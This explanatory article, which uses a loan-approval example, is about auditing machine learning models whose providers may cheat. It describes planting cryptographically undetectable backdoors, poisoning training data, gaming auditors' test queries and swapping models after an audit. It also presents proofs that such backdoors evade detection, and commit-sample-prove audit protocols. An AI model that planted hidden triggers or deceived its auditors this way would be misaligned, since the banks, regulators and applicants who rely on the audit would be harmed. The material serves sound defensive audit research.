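# Auditing Machine Learning Models Against Manipulation: Provable Guarantees for Trained Models, Training Runs and Live Queries

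## Who could cheat, where, and what an audit can promise

An audit of a machine learning model is a check, by someone other than the company that built it, on whether the model has a stated property, such as erring in fewer than 5% of cases or approving women and men at similar rates. A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets by fitting them to past examples. Nobody writes down the model's rules, and auditors can't simply read them off the weights of a large model, so they depend heavily on testing the model and on what its maker tells them.

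Lawmakers increasingly require audits of machine learning models. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite the EU's AI Act, Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act. They see a weakness in the company under audit controlling access to the system, the training data and the usage statistics. Statistics are enough if the company is honest, but if it might cheat, the auditor also needs cryptography, the mathematics of what people who distrust one another can hide from or prove to each other. A provable guarantee is a theorem of the form "if these assumptions hold, a company that cheats in this way escapes detection with at most this probability". How useful it is depends on whether the assumptions and the way of cheating match the case at hand.

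### The loan model

A bank wants a program that takes an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount and outputs "approve" or "refuse". The bank lacks the computing power and the expertise to train one, so it hires an outside company. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues introduced this example in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu retell it with a startup as the outside company in *Backdoors in ML Models* (2026), lecture notes from MIT.

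Four parties have a stake. The provider trains the model or runs it as a service, and may be dishonest. The bank pays for the model and bears the loss when borrowers default. A regulator wants to know whether the model treats applicants lawfully, and each applicant sees one decision. Either the regulator or the bank can be the auditor, and the bank takes that role whenever it tests what it has bought. If a bank hosts the model itself and answers the regulator's questions, it acts as the provider in that audit.

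How much an auditor can find out depends first on access to the model. An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs, while one with white-box access has the model's full description, including its weights. Regulators often have only black-box access, with no training data, code or documentation.

### Seven places to cheat

The first place a provider can cheat is the training data. It can relabel good borrowers from one district as defaulters and then train the model honestly on the altered data. An auditor who never sees the data will find only that the model refuses people from that district, which seems to reflect real past defaults.

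Training also uses random numbers, for the starting weights and the order of the examples. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues note that reordering the data may be enough to make a model perform significantly worse. Goldwasser and colleagues showed, for two simple kinds of neural network, that a provider can use the client's own data and the prescribed algorithm and plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. The backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the output by slightly altering the input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an auditor can't detect the tampering with any efficient test, even after inspecting the weights, the data and the random numbers.

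A cruder method is to edit the training code, for example to make the model misjudge everyone from a particular postcode. Reading the code helps only if the provider actually ran it. Even more crudely, the provider can train the model normally and then change the weights before handing them over. This leaves no trace in the data or the training logs, and an auditor with white-box access would have to recognise the change among millions of unexplained numbers.

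The provider can also cheat in the answers it gives during the audit. If the regulator sends a recognisable batch of test applications, the provider can approve a few more women in that batch and leave the model unchanged. An auditor with black-box access sees only the doctored answers, while the discriminating model still judges real applicants. Godinot and colleagues cite a similar case from a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool for advertisements. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators were using to look for scam adverts, ran the same searches, and deleted the scam adverts it found. The regulators then saw fewer scam adverts, and Meta avoided the cost of checking advertisers systematically.

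A provider can pass an audit honestly and still replace the model the next day, perhaps only to save money. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cryptographic tools for AI, describes how providers might advertise one model and serve a cheaper variant, either the same model with its weights rounded to fewer digits or a smaller model trained to imitate it. The audit has usually ended by the time of the swap, and an applicant who receives a single refusal has nothing to compare it with.

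The last place someone could cheat is the application form. A provider that has planted a backdoor at one of the earlier stages can sell what Goldwasser and colleagues call a "profile-cleaning" service, telling a customer to request, say, 20,013 rather than 20,000 so that the model approves the loan. The applicant cheats with inside help, the bank is left with the bad debt, and anyone reviewing the file sees an ordinary request for an odd sum. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges in its research agenda, *Information Theory and Cryptography*, that it might be impossible to detect a backdoor before the model meets its trigger.

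### Why an inside adversary is different

Most research on corrupted training data assumes that the attacker is an outsider. In data poisoning, the outsider slips bad examples into the data of an honest provider, who wants an accurate model and defends against the attack. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe what changes when the provider is the attacker.

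The usual analysis of poisoning assumes that an outsider can poison at most some fraction of the training data, and in one common version the poisoned examples may not outnumber the clean ones. A dishonest provider has no such limit. It can use no clean data at all, or skip the data and set the weights directly. Telling it to run a defence against poisoning achieves little, since it can ignore the instruction and claim it complied. An outside auditor also has less information than a provider cleaning its own data. The provider can inspect the data and the model, but the auditor typically isn't allowed to see either, because both are trade secrets.

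So similar symptoms are not enough for defences against poisoning to carry over. Luck and colleagues conclude that the auditor should stop looking for bad data and aim to guarantee that any model which passes has the stated property, however the provider produced it. This seems right to me as a specification, but it leaves open what kind of property an audit can establish.

### Three kinds of claim

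Some claims concern average behaviour over a distribution, meaning the stream of applications the bank expects to receive. The error rate is one: the probability that the model's output on a randomly drawn application differs from the correct one. Another is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

d = P(approve | group 1) − P(approve | group 0)

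If the model approves 62% of one group and 55% of the other, the gap is 7 percentage points, and the auditor passes the model if the gap, in either direction, is within an agreed tolerance. The gap doesn't depend on who would repay, so a model that tossed a coin for every applicant would have no gap.

Claims about every input, such as "no small change to any application flips the decision", are far stronger than claims about averages. The person concerned cares about a single instance, "this decision about this applicant is correct". An average error rate cannot establish either claim. A model with a 1% error rate makes about 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 applications, whether they fall at random or all affect one village. *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, 2026) gives the example of a patient who wants to know whether the diagnosis from their own medical file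 is right, even if the model is 99% accurate on a benchmark.

The remaining kind of claim is that someone correctly executed a stated procedure. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides these claims by stage. In training, the claim is that the weights came from running the declared program on the declared data. In testing, the claim is that a reported score came from running the model on the declared test set. In use, the claim is that a given decision is the model's actual output on a given application.

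Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan write the claim that a model was trained correctly as Train(Data, Randomness) = h, where h is the finished model, and warn that it does not imply that h is accurate, robust or fair. A training run that follows the specified procedure exactly will still produce a bad model if the loan records it uses are forged. A model with a very low error rate may also have come from a process that violated every term of the contract.

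### What a sample can establish

Averages yield to sampling, and one inequality does much of the work. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent random quantities, each Xᵢ lying between aᵢ and bᵢ, and let Sₙ be their sum, with expected value E[Sₙ]. Hoeffding's inequality, in the two-sided form given by MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, holds for every t > 0:

P(|Sₙ − E[Sₙ]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²)

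For an error rate, Xᵢ is 1 if the model gets the i-th application wrong and 0 otherwise. Every range is then 1, so the sum in the denominator is n. With t = nδ, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by δ or more is at most 2e^(−2nδ²). Luck and colleagues use this bound with 10,000 samples and δ = 0.02, which gives 2e^(−8), or about 0.0007. An auditor who measures a 4% error rate on 10,000 applications can therefore put the true rate between 2% and 6%, with less than one chance in a thousand of being wrong. Halving the margin at the same confidence requires four times as many samples.

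Small samples are much less useful. If the auditor accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, 1,000 applications give a margin of about 6 points either way. This affects fairness audits most, because the auditor must estimate each group's approval rate separately. If only 500 of the 10,000 applicants belong to the minority, the margin on that group's rate is nearly 9 points, wider than the 7-point gap in the example above.

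The inequality holds for any model, however large or malicious, provided the audit meets several conditions. The auditor must draw the applications independently from the real stream, the provider must have fixed the model without knowing the draw, and the answers must come from that model. The auditor also needs the correct answers, and in lending nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Even when all these conditions are met, the audit can miss rare inputs. If a trigger turns up by accident in one application in a million, a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing none.

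### The cryptographic tools

Auditors can use cryptography to hold a provider to its model and its answers. Most cryptography rests on computational assumptions, which are unproved beliefs that nobody can solve a certain problem in feasible time. For example, 5⁶ = 15,625 leaves remainder 8 when divided by the prime 23. Reversing the calculation means finding the exponent of 5 that gives remainder 8. With 23 there are only 22 exponents to try, but with a suitable prime a thousand digits long, nobody has published a method that would finish in feasible time on a conventional computer. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan list this kind of exponentiation among their candidates for a one-way function, one that is easy to compute and infeasible to invert, though nobody has proved that any such function exists.

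A security proof shows how to use any method of breaking the scheme to solve the problem assumed to be hard, so either the scheme is secure or the assumption is false. Dishonest providers can use the same reasoning to hide backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient detector of their hidden backdoors would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

"Hidden" here means computationally indistinguishable. Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test accepts samples from each with almost the same probability, with a difference that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in the problem size. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time don't meet this standard, because counting heads in 100,000 tosses tells them apart with an error below 1%. A good pseudorandom generator does meet it. It expands a secret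 seed of 256 random bits into a million bits that no known efficient test can tell from coin tosses, even though it can produce only a tiny fraction of all million-bit strings. An auditor with unlimited time could try every seed, so the definition covers only auditors whose computing time is limited.

A commitment is a short published value that fixes a file without revealing it. The provider joins a long random string to the file of weights, applies a hash function (a public procedure that turns any file into a short string) and publishes the result, perhaps 64 characters. The commitment is binding if nobody can feasibly find a second file that produces the same 64 characters, and hiding if the characters reveal nothing about the weights. Hiding depends on the random string. If the provider committed to a single loan decision without one, anybody could hash "approve" and "refuse" and see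 which matched. A commitment does not show that the model is good.

Digital signatures tie a message to a person. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching verification key that anyone can use to check a signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature on a new message, even after seeing many genuine ones. A regulator could sign the commitment to a model that has passed its audit, so that the bank can confirm which model the regulator approved. A dishonest provider can also use signatures, by building the check into the model so that a valid signature hidden in an application's details acts as the trigger.

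A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. In the example above with the number 8, the prover wants to show that it knows the exponent x for which 5ˣ leaves remainder 8 when divided by 23, without disclosing that x is 6.

1. The prover picks a random number r from 0 to 21 and sends the remainder of 5ʳ. With r = 3, that is 10.
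2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks either for r or for r + x, with 22 subtracted if the sum exceeds 21.
3. The verifier checks the reply. If it is r = 3, then 5³ must leave 10. If it is r + x = 9, then 5⁹ must leave the same remainder as 10 × 8, and both leave 11.

Each reply on its own is a uniformly random number, so the verifier learns nothing about x. Anyone who could answer both questions could subtract one reply from the other to get x. A prover who does not know x can therefore prepare for at most one question, and fails at least half the time. After 20 rounds, with fresh random choices in each, the probability that such a prover has passed every round is below one in a million. This is the proof's soundness, the guarantee that the verifier accepts a dishonest prover only with a small, stated probability. Completeness is the matching guarantee for honest provers, whom the verifier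 should always accept.

In a model audit, the hidden data are the weights and the random string used in the commitment. The public statement might be that the committed model errs on at most 4% of a particular list of 10,000 applications. Soundness covers only that statement. To bound the error rate on the bank's future applicants, the auditor still needs Hoeffding's inequality and its conditions. One condition is that the model was chosen independently of the list, which fails if the provider saw the list before committing.

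## What examining a finished model cannot rule out

Once the provider has delivered the loan model, the obvious check is to run some applications through it and look for bad decisions. If a fraction p of all applications would get a bad decision, and the bank draws n of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1/10,000 and n = 10,000, this comes to 63%, and reaching 99% takes about 46,000 applications. By the same formula, if 10,000 random applications turn up nothing bad, the bank can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 are bad.

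Now suppose the model misbehaves only when an application contains one particular string of 128 random bits. A random string matches it with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹. A bank that had tested a billion random strings every second since the Big Bang would have about one chance in a trillion of having found it. But anyone who knows the string can trigger the misbehavior every time, so the rate of accidental failures that spot checks measure doesn't limit how often the provider's customers can cause failures deliberately.

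An auditor can do better than draw applications at random by choosing each test based on earlier answers, reading the weights, or using a scanner trained on thousands of sabotaged models. Goldwasser and colleagues defined undetectability through a game to cover all these methods at once.

### The distinguishing game

The provider has an honest training program and a crooked one. Both produce a model, but the crooked one also produces the secret key to a backdoor that works on any application. The game runs as follows.

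1. A referee tosses a coin out of the auditor's sight and runs either the honest or the crooked program.
2. The auditor examines the resulting model, using any efficient method.
3. The auditor outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "honest".

The auditor's advantage is the gap between two probabilities:

| P(output 1, given an honest model) − P(output 1, given a backdoored model) |

An auditor who flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.85, the difference between the two rates. An auditor who flags every model, or decides by tossing a coin, has an advantage of zero. The backdoor is undetectable if the two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable, meaning that every efficient auditor's advantage is negligible once the key is long enough.

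The game has a black-box and a white-box form, which differ in how much access the auditor has to the model. In the version that Vaikuntanathan and colleagues teach, a white-box auditor also receives the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker form for an auditor who sees only averages, much like a regulator reading a provider's table of error rates.

The definition allows the auditor to know exactly how the malicious program works, except for the key. It also covers every efficient test, including tests not yet invented.

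### What the theorems establish

The black-box theorem assumes that unforgeable digital signatures exist, which follows if one-way functions exist. Under that assumption, every training program for any kind of model has a malicious counterpart that plants a backdoor no auditor can detect by querying the model any feasible number of times.

The proof shows that if forging signatures is infeasible, so is detecting the backdoor by querying the model. The honest and backdoored models agree on every application except those that carry a valid signature under the provider's key. An auditor who saw any difference between them must therefore have forged a signature without knowing the secret key.

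A bank has good reason to insist on white-box access, because an auditor who can read the weights may be able to see the part of the model that checks signatures. The bank would still struggle to prove harm. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, even with the full description, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Past examples of fraudulent applications don't help anyone construct a new one either. The bank also can't count on a little extra training to disrupt the mechanism, because a provider can rewrite any neural network so that it behaves exactly as before but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method.

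For some models, white-box access doesn't help. One theorem covers random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through a layer of random weights and cosines and trains only the final layer. Here the auditor sees all the weights, the training data and the random numbers that the provider used. The assumption is that even quantum computers cannot feasibly solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One of these is to estimate the distance between the closest points of a given grid. If the assumption holds, no efficient auditor can tell the backdoored model from an honest one, although every application has a close neighbour that gets the opposite decision. (The proof needs a technical condition, that no application's score lies almost exactly on the line between approval and refusal.)

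As before, a scanner that works on these models could be used to solve the hard problem. Suppose someone has a batch of numbers that is either truly random or comes from a source that, under the lattice assumption, nobody can feasibly tell from random. They could run the prescribed training program with those numbers and scan the resulting model. Truly random numbers give an honest model and the other source gives a backdoored one, so the scan would show which source the numbers came from. Because training is fast, this would quickly solve a problem that cryptographers believe has no fast solution. Anyone who sells a scanner guaranteed to catch every backdoor in this family of models is in effect claiming to have broken the lattice problems on which much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers depends.

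A companion result, for which the paper gives a proof sketch, covers a simple network with one layer of random weights and ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The auditor again sees everything. This result instead assumes that the planted clique problem is hard. In that problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair of guests at a party know each other, and the host may have secretly introduced a small group so that all its members know one another. If the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of guests, nobody knows an efficient way to tell whether the host did so. The backdoor works in only one direction, which is enough for a corrupt loan service that wants to turn refusals into approvals.

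### How far the results reach

Neither white-box theorem covers the kind of network a bank would probably buy. Both apply to networks with a single hidden layer whose random weights are never trained, whereas developers normally train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended white-box undetectability to deep networks with a fixed random first layer, later layers that roughly preserve distances, and whole-number inputs. Their result concerns a different manipulation, which gives very different inputs almost the same output, and even unlimited computing power barely helps an auditor detect it.

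Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that someone without the key to the 2022 lattice-based backdoor can efficiently find manipulated inputs that are better than the key holder's. The provider's tampering stays hidden, but any power it gives over the model is also available to a capable outsider.

The theorems also assume that the input is long enough. In the signature case, the application must be longer than the signature, which is typically about 64 bytes. Name and address fields can hold that much, but a few coarse numbers can't. If the model receives only an age (80 values), an income band (500) and a loan band (500), there are 20 million possible applications, and the bank can run them all and keep a complete table of the model's decisions. Restricting the inputs may reduce accuracy somewhat, but I expect many banks would find that worth considering for a loan model.

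Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, use a statistical argument to prove a related limit. Without assumptions about the attacker, no detector can work universally unless the data can take only a very small number of values. They add that detection can still succeed in specific scenarios, as published methods have shown. So an auditor who reports a clean scan should also say which attacks the scanner was designed to find.

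How the attacker gets at the model also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of the training examples cannot install a trigger rule that is cryptographically hard to reconstruct. A training program that installs the rule from labelled examples has learned the rule from them, so a defender with as many examples can run the same program and learn it too. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, a rule with a simple secret key became easier to install and easier to reconstruct at the same time. When the key was chosen to make the rule hard to learn, both the attacker and the defender stayed at chance.

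This offers some reassurance to an honest provider worried about outsiders, but much less to the bank, because the defender needs full access to the model and a supply of inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers. A bank is unlikely to have those labelled inputs before it has uncovered a fraud. Kaneko's result also concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, and leaves open whether an auditor can detect that one exists. A dishonest provider can also manipulate more than labels. The backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues are inserted through the weights and the random numbers.

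### Accuracy is testable, robustness in general is not

The bank can still measure accuracy on clean samples, as Vafa, Alam and Saalmann observe in *Backdoors in ML* (2026), lecture notes from the same MIT course. It can also measure the demographic parity gap by sampling.

However, passing these tests is no evidence against a backdoor. If backdoored models were measurably less accurate than honest ones, an auditor could detect them by measuring accuracy, but the theorems rule out such detection. A model with an undetectable backdoor is therefore about as accurate as the one the honest program would have produced, so its provider has good reason to welcome an accuracy audit.

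The same reasoning rules out a general test for robustness, the property that no small change to an application flips the decision. Imagine an ideal training program whose models are perfectly robust, and a crooked version that plants an undetectable backdoor, which lets a small change flip the decision on any application. An efficient test that passed the first program's models and failed the second's would detect the backdoor, so no such test exists. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this applies to any robust training method invented later, as long as someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in it.

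The theorem excludes only an efficient test that works for models in general. A cautious test may refuse to certify either model, which is safe but not very useful. An auditor with white-box access may also be able to certify a restricted family of models with no known undetectable backdoor.

Looking for fragile decisions and treating them as signs of tampering doesn't work well either, because honest models have them too. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues use a result known as Talagrand's inequality to show how common they are. Suppose an input consists of n independent yes/no fields and the model is wrong on a fraction μ of inputs. Then the share of inputs within b changes of a wrong answer is at least

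1 − e^(−b²/n) / μ

With 10,000 fields and a 1% error rate, about 300 changes are enough to reach a wrong answer from 99% of inputs. The fields in real loan applications aren't independent, so the figure is only a guide. A planted backdoor can work with far fewer changes, but the auditor has no efficient general way to find those changes.

### Judging one application at a time

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a different task, in which the auditor judges one suspicious application rather than the whole model. An attacker changes the model's output on at most a fraction ε of inputs, including one trigger chosen at random. The defender then receives either the original model with an ordinary input or the altered model with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

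The rarity of altered answers makes spot checks fail, but it helps the defender here. Because almost all of the altered model's answers are still the original ones, the defender can use its answers on random inputs to learn what the answer on the suspicious input should be, then compare that with the answer the model gives. With unlimited computing power, this works reliably exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers the family of models can produce. Efficient defenders succeed for any family that is efficiently learnable, but under stronger cryptographic assumptions they fail for the family of all reasonably sized programs.

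The trigger must be chosen at random because, as Christiano and colleagues note, planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose it. They also give a fast check for decision trees of moderate size, which might interest lenders, but the proof assumes that every possible input is equally likely, which is far from true of loan applications.

### The same limit on privacy audits

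A model trained on borrowers' records may reveal some of them. Differential privacy is the standard mathematical promise that it won't reveal much. A training program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set E of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ close to zero, adding or removing one borrower makes any outcome at most about 11% more likely. A regulator might try to check the promise by sending test datasets to the provider's training service and examining the models it returns.

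Even when the provider is honest, such audits can disprove a privacy guarantee but not prove one. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that they yield lower bounds on the privacy parameters, while a guarantee requires a proved upper bound. An audit that finds ε to be at least 0.5 refutes a promise of 0.1, but it cannot confirm a promise of 1 because the true value might be 50. Audits are still useful for catching bugs, and with well-chosen datasets and enough training runs, the best ones produce bounds that approach the true value.

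In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026) prove that if unforgeable signatures exist, every differentially private training program has a counterpart that a dishonest provider can use to violate privacy as badly as it likes, and that no efficient auditor can tell the two programs apart by queries. The counterpart can reveal the entire training set to whoever holds the secret key while looking private to everyone else. The same holds if the auditor queries a finished model instead of the training service. The proof follows the black-box theorem for backdoors, and Bell and colleagues conclude that privacy can be verified only if the provider takes part in an interactive proof about the training itself.

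### What "no backdoor found" is worth to the bank

Scanners do find backdoors in practice. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a programme to develop such scanners in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Some scanners look for statistical oddities in the weights. They are fast and do best on small models when the auditor has comparable reference models, but are much less effective on large ones. Others try to reconstruct the backdoor's trigger, which takes more computing and was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. Techniques that worked on images often failed on text.

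Honest training can also produce accidental weaknesses that an attacker could exploit much like planted triggers, so finding one doesn't prove that the provider cheated. Reese and colleagues warn that defenders can't be certain a model is clean even after trying to remove a backdoor. They describe large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs and the triggers can be as subtle as an abstract concept.

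An invented example shows how much a clean scan should reassure the bank. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 providers plant a backdoor. Half of the 200 use crude methods that the scanner catches nine times out of ten, and the other half use methods that no efficient scan can detect. Ignoring false alarms, the scanner catches 90 of the 200, leaving 110 among the 9,910 providers that pass. A clean scan therefore lowers the probability of a backdoor from 2% to about 1.1%. Better scanners could catch the remaining ten providers that use crude methods, but no number of efficient scans would bring the probability below 1%.

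The scan is therefore worth paying for if the bank mainly fears careless or unskilled attackers. If it fears a competent provider with money at stake, a clean result should barely reduce its concern. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. For the bank, this means taking "no backdoor found" to cover only the kinds of backdoor the scanner knows to look for, and seeking protection by controlling the training randomness or by disarming a backdoor without finding it.

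## Certifying a committed model on fresh data

The bank can't rule out a hidden backdoor, but it can measure how often the loan model errs and how differently it treats two groups. Many providers won't share the model's weights, because the weights are valuable and can leak information about the borrowers in the training data.

Such a provider can instead commit to the weights and prove in zero knowledge that the committed model reaches a certain score. Whether that score predicts the model's performance on the bank's future applicants depends on when the provider learned which applications would be used to calculate it.

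### Proving a score without showing the model

The provider first rewrites the model's calculations as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, keeping only remainders after division by a large prime. Because the weights of a neural network are fractions, the provider must scale them up and round them. Some steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, are neither sums nor products. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains that provers usually handle these steps by showing that each input and its output appear together in a precomputed table.

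The provider then proves that the committed weights produce a set of answers for a list of applications, and that the number of wrong answers is below the agreed limit. The auditor sees the list, the commitment and the proof, but not the weights. Researchers have built such proofs for decision trees, neural networks that classify images and several older kinds of classifier. A proof about the demographic parity gap works the same way, but counts approvals in each group instead of mistakes.

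These proofs take far more computing than the model itself, and the work grows with the length of the list. Scaramuzza and colleagues, who use audits of financial risk models as their test case, conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs are the right tool for on-demand audits, where methods that need less computing can't give the same guarantees. A regulator's occasional inspection of a loan model is one such audit.

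### Commit, sample, prove

The protocol that Luck and colleagues call commit-sample-prove has three steps. Let h be the model and ρ a random string.

1. The provider computes the commitment com = Commit(h; ρ) and sends it to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws n applications independently from the stream that the model will face, and sends this audit set S to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that it knows an h and a ρ that produce com, and that h passes an agreed test on S.

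If the auditor swaps the first two steps, the commitment still binds the provider and the proof is still sound. But the provider could then choose the model after seeing the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies, and the proof shows only that the model does well on that sample.

Luck and colleagues tested how much a provider can manipulate an audit if it sees the audit data before committing to a model. They used six public datasets that are common in fairness research, two of them about credit, and gave the auditor 1,000 records in most cases. In one experiment, a provider who knew the audit set passed with over 99% accuracy, but the same model scored under 30% on fresh records from the same source. In the fairness experiments, the gap between men and women was close to zero on the audit set and close to 100 percentage points on fresh data. Most of these models were decision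 trees. The difference was smaller but still serious for a neural network trained on employment records, which had 89% accuracy on the audit set and 70% on held-out records.

Knowing only a small fraction of the audit set was enough for the provider to mislead the accuracy and fairness audits. A proof that the provider ran the declared training program would still have been valid, and two standard statistical tests that compare training data with audit data did not expose the deception.

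### What the auditor learns from a pass

Even with the steps in the right order, the auditor sees only a sample, so it can't establish exactly the property it wants. The theorem therefore uses three conditions. For an error rate with a limit t and a margin δ, they are:

- **Target:** the true error rate is at most t.
- **Test:** the error rate on S is at most t + δ.
- **Relaxed property:** the true error rate is at most t + 2δ.

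The first margin protects an honest provider from an unlucky sample, and the second allows for a dishonest provider getting a lucky one.

Suppose that any model meeting the target fails the test with probability at most p₁, and any model violating the relaxed property passes it with probability at most p₂. Suppose also that the commitment and the proof system are secure, and that a false proof succeeds with probability at most κ. Luck and colleagues prove that an honest provider whose model meets the target fails with probability at most p₁. A dishonest provider whose model violates the relaxed property passes with probability at most about p₂ + κ, however it produced the model. For error rates, Hoeffding's inequality bounds both p₁ and p₂ by 2e^(−2nδ²).

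With a limit of 5%, a margin of 2 percentage points and 10,000 applications, the auditor accepts an observed error rate of up to 7%. If the model passes, the auditor concludes that its true error rate is at most 9%. A model with a higher true error rate passes with probability at most 2e^(−8), or about 0.0007, plus the tiny κ.

A model certified at 5% may still err in more than 5% of cases. If a bank needs the true error rate to be at most 5%, it can set the limit at 3%, use a margin of 1 percentage point and accept an observed rate of up to 4%. With this margin, the same confidence requires 40,000 applications.

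The theorem gives no guarantee about whether a model between the two limits will pass. In practice the test is stricter than the bound suggests. A model with a true error rate of 8% would need an observed rate of 7% or less to pass, and the chance of that, calculated directly, is about one in ten thousand.

The 0.0007 figure also applies to only one attempt. A provider that could submit 1,000 bad models, each tested on a new sample, might have up to a 49% chance of getting at least one certified. The auditor should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a smaller failure probability from the start.

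### Why the theorem holds

The proof is short if the commitment determines a single model, which someone with a special key could extract from the commitment as soon as the provider sends it. Suppose that model's true error rate is above 9%. It passes the test only if its error rate on the sample is at least 2 points below its true error rate. The auditor draws the sample after receiving the commitment, so the model can't depend on the draw, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this gap to 2e^(−8). The provider can otherwise pass only by proving a false statement, which succeeds with probability at most κ.

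The argument must be longer when the commitment is a hash, because many files share each hash, even if nobody can feasibly find two that do. In principle, a provider might hold several models with the same hash and pick one after seeing S.

To exclude this, the proof uses an extractor, a program that can run the provider's code, rewind it and run it again with a different sample. The extractor recovers a model h from the first run. It then draws a fresh sample S′, reruns the code until it succeeds again, and recovers a model h′. If h and h′ differ, the provider's code has produced two files with the same commitment, which is supposed to be infeasible. If they are the same, h existed before the extractor drew S′ and has passed a test on data independent of h. The extractor needs only two tries on average, so an efficient way to cheat would also give an efficient way to break the commitment.

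Luck and colleagues prove that the weights stay secret from an auditor who follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. They note that this guarantee extends to a dishonest auditor if the underlying proof system is secure against one. The strict definition of secrecy also requires the chance that an honest provider fails to be negligible in the cryptographic sense, and 0.0007 is too large to qualify. An auditor who uses the sample sizes above must therefore settle for a slightly weaker definition.

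### Auditing fairness for a small group

The same protocol works for the demographic parity gap, but the auditor has to estimate two approval rates, and each can be off by δ. The test therefore accepts an observed gap of up to t + 2δ, and a pass shows that the true gap is at most t + 4δ. The failure probability is at most

4e^(−2mδ²)

where m is the number of applicants in the smaller group. The size of the whole audit set doesn't appear in the formula.

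Suppose the limit is 5 points and 500 of the 10,000 applicants belong to a minority. With a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 4e^(−0.4), or about 2.7. Since no probability exceeds 1, this bound is uninformative. To reduce the bound to one in a thousand, the auditor has to widen the margin to 9.1 points, which makes the guarantee very weak. The table shows how the guarantee improves with more minority applicants.

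| Applicants in the smaller group | Margin δ (points) | Largest observed gap accepted | True gap guaranteed to be at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.1 | 23.2 | 41.4 |
| 2,000 | 4.6 | 14.1 | 23.2 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 10.8 | 16.5 |
| 10,400 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 13.0 |

In the first row, the auditor can't exclude a model that approves 70% of the majority and 30% of the minority. The guaranteed limit is this high partly because the formula treats both groups as if they were as small as the minority. Giving each group its own margin lowers it from 41 points to about 27, which is still far too high for a regulator to rely on.

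The auditor can sample fewer applicants by drawing separately from each group. The gap depends only on the approval rates within the groups, so the auditor can take 10,400 people from each, about 21,000 in all. If the minority makes up 5% of applicants, the auditor would have to draw about 208,000 applications from the whole stream to get 10,400 from the minority. Separate draws do require a record of each applicant's group.

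Because a parity audit needs no repayment records, any genuine application will do, including one from last week.

### When audit data are public or reused

Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for auditing private models and found six at least partly exposed to providers who know or choose the data in advance. Three are exposed as designed. P2NIA has the provider supply the audit data, and Confidential-PROFITT assumes that the provider commits honestly to the training data on which it proves fairness. The third, Confidential-DPproof, concerns privacy. The other three schemes prove accuracy without saying when the provider sees the audit set, but their designers suggest using public datasets. Luck and colleagues conclude that these three become safe if the auditor uses their proofs in step 3 of the new protocol.

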